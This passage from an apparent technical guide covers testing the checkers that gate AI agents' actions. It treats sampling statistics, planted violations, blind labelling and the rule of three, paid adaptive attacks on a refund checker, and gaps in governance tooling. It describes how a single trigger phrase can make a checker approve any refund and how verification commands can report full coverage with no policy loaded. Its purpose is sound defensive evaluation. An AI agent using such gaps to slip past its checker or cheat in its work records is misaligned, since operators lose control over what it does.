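In the earlier example, a forum's checker allowed 989,060 of a million posts, including 50 violations, and moderators read only the posts it flagged.

A random sample of 10,000 allowed posts would contain

10,000 × 50 / 989,060 ≈ 0.5 misses

on average. At two minutes per post, reading the sample takes 333 hours, and there is a 60 percent chance that it contains no misses at all. If it contains one, scaling up gives an estimate of 99 misses, about twice the true number. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss, the forum would have to read about 57,500 posts, which takes more than 1,900 hours.

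CAISI warns that evaluators who spot-check records of agents' work for cheating may miss infrequent behaviour. It suggests having language models read all the records, starting with deliberately over-sensitive reviewers whose false alarms people can discard later. The forum could review its allowed posts the same way, but it would still miss any violation that the extra reviewers also cleared.

### Reading the riskiest posts first

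The forum can find more misses by reading more of the posts where it expects them. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 20,000 posts that scored just below the checker's threshold. Reading 5,000 posts from that group and 5,000 from the rest would give these results on average:

| Group | Posts | Misses | Posts read | Misses found | Each found miss represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 10 | 4 |
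| All others | 969,060 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 194 |

With the same 10,000 readings, the forum now finds about 10 misses instead of 0.5. But the sample is no longer representative, so the forum has to weight each miss by the figure in the last column. Without the weights, it would estimate 989 misses in total from ten misses in 10,000 posts. Even with them, chance can still shift the estimate a lot, because a single miss found in the second group adds 194.

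Risk-weighted sampling also tends to find the kinds of miss that the operator already expects. A well-disguised violation may get a very low score, so the forum needs to keep reading some low-scoring posts. The shop could weight its samples by amount, account age and number of earlier refusals, but this would have the same limitation.

### Planting known violations

The forum can also write violations itself and mix them with real posts. The software can use a hidden marker, withheld from the checker, to remove the planted posts before anyone sees them. If the checker misses 15 of 300 planted posts, the estimated miss rate is 5 percent, though sampling error means the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 8 percent.

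This estimate applies to the planted violations, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. If the testers copy posts that moderators removed last year, they mostly select violations that the checker already caught, and the measured miss rate will be too low. If they invent elaborate disguises, the measured rate will be too high. Testers can usefully add violations that users reported after the checker had allowed them, though users mostly report what is visible and offensive and rarely notice a fraudulent refund or obscure jargon. The forum must also keep the planted posts out of the checker's training data, or next month's test will measure how well the checker memorised them.

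### Labels from people who haven't seen the verdict

Both methods depend on someone deciding correctly whether a post breaks the rules. That person shouldn't see the checker's verdict first, because knowing that the software allowed a post makes it easier to overlook a problem.

When violations are rare, independent readers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If a reader wrongly labels 0.5 percent of permitted posts as violations, a random sample of 10,000 posts produces about 50 false misses and, on average, only 0.5 real ones. Having a second reader recheck the posts labelled as misses removes most of the false ones but doesn't recover violations that the first reader overlooked, so the final count tends to be too low. The second reader should therefore also recheck some of the posts that the first reader considered permitted.

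Labelling with a language model saves time, but the model may miss the same violations as the checker. CAISI combines the scores of several independent models and treats disagreements among them as a sign that a rule may need clarifying. It also saves the labels that human reviewers assign, so it can test later versions of its review software against them. The forum could do this too, as long as it relabels old posts when the policy changes.

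### What 300 clean trials show

If the checker catches all 300 planted violations, its miss rate could still be above zero. With a true miss rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, it gives an upper bound of 1 percent, close to the exact value of 0.99 percent. It is poor for very small tests. For ten clean trials, it gives 30 percent, while the exact formula gives 26 percent.

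Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula for any level of confidence. Their paper is about small medical trials, and it warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, someone who checks the forum's sample carelessly and misses every violation will also report that the sample is clean.

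With 300 planted violations, the bound limits the share of violations that the checker misses, whereas with 10,000 allowed posts, it limits the share of allowed posts that are violations, here to 0.03 percent. At that rate, 989,060 allowed posts could still include 297 violations. If the checker caught 950 violations and missed 297, its recall would be only 76 percent.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the cases the operator cares about. For example, 300 rewordings of one request to a rule engine are not independent trials.

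### Attackers don't send random samples

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average miss rate for the kind of cases tested, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose a certain phrase makes the checker allow any refund, and the phrase occurs in one in 10,000 complaints of the kind tested. A test of 300 complaints has a 97 percent chance of not including it. The phrase adds only 0.01 percent to the average miss rate, well within the bound, but an attacker who discovers it succeeds every time.

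To test for this, the shop can pay people to attack a copy of the system, let them see the verdicts, and count how many attempts they need. Each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts aren't independent and a whole campaign counts as one trial. If ten separate campaigns fail, the 95 percent upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 26 percent, and that bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge. Running a fixed list of attacks can't replace these campaigns. One of Fujiyama and Shamim's judges withstood every attack on their fixed list but failed in eight of 12 cases against an attacker who adapted.

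### Published checks and their gaps

Published specifications can supply some of these tests. Saha's conformance rules suggest several for the shop. An unreadable request must get a "deny" with the reason "malformed", and a second report on the same permit must get the answer "accepted: false". If the tester attaches an invented condition to a permit, the enforcement point must not issue the refund and must report "not_attempted". Schrock's rules add the faults and replays described above, but the draft describes its profile as experimental and says nobody has independently audited it.

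Microsoft's toolkit has commands for checking whether its controls are active. They can expose a system whose dashboard shows the status "governed" although nobody has loaded any policies. According to Microsoft's list of limitations and Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation*, the commands check different things:

| Command | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `agt verify` | Whether the software can load ten expected components |
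| `agt verify --evidence` with `--strict` | A file from the running system that lists its policies, denial rules, tools and log settings; fails if this evidence is missing or weak |
| `agt audit` | Which policies are loaded, and whether the defaults are permissive |
| `agt doctor` | Whether all components have started correctly |

The basic `agt verify` can give a system an A and 100 percent coverage without any policy in force. For example, its "policy bypass" check only confirms that the component for resolving conflicts between policies exists. The evidence mode is much more useful, but the running system produces the evidence file itself. None of the four commands sends a forbidden refund to see whether it fails, so they can't replace the one-cent tests.

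Policy files also need testing before they go live. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives the example of a typing error that silently disables every denial rule. Microsoft's tools check the format of a policy file before a developer saves it to the shared code, then test the policy engine again during the build. The shop should add its own test requests with known answers. A request for 100.00 euros to the original card must give "allow", while a request for 100.01 euros, or for any amount to a different card, must give "escalate".

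Microsoft tests whether the .NET and Rust versions of its Agent Control Specification return identical verdicts for the same input. This catches differences between the versions, but both would return the same wrong verdict if the policy were wrong.

Saha is unusually open about what the reference implementation, onedoor, lacks. Besides the missing channel protection and the trouble with amounts written as text, the draft lists two gaps that matter for the shop:

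- An experimental connector for a gateway called LiteLLM reports on an action when it receives the permit, before the action has happened. Such a report can't reflect whether the refund succeeded. Saha labels the connector non-conformant.
- The draft lets an enforcement point resume an approved action by referring to the approval. The onedoor library supports this, but its packaged web interface doesn't accept the reference yet.

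Other gaps have been closed. An earlier revision listed the release of unused budget reservations as missing, but the program now includes it. Tests check that a reported permit never loses its reservation and that running the clean-up twice can't push a budget counter below zero. An operator who adopts onedoor should write a test for each remaining acknowledged gap and rerun it after every update.

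The shop should rerun the relevant tests whenever it changes a policy, model, prompt, tool or key, and run all of them on a fixed schedule. The limits in the last column are examples, which each operator has to set before seeing the results:

| Failure | Test | Measure | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered or reused verdict | Change one part of a test verdict; present permits twice, late and from the wrong sender | Payments without a valid permit | One payment: stop automatic refunds until engineers fix the fault |
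| Changed rules or log | Raise the limit with the agent's credential; edit and shorten a copy of the log | Changes that succeed or go unnoticed | One change: revoke the credential and compare the live policy with the approved one |
| Bypassed check | Try a marked one-cent refund on every route; disconnect, delay and crash the checker | Markers on the provider's statement | One marker: block the route and search past statements for its use |
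| Missed violation | Plant violations; read a risk-weighted sample with independent labels | Estimated miss rate and its upper bound | Upper bound above 10 percent for forum posts, or one forbidden refund: send similar cases to a person |
| Miss found by an adapting attacker | Pay testers to attack a copy | Attempts before the first success | Success within the three attempts that the shop allows per order: remove the checker's power to approve such refunds |
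| Leaked data | Plant fake secrets; compare paired requests | Secrets outside their permitted store; consistent differences within pairs | One secret or difference: block that output and delete the copies |
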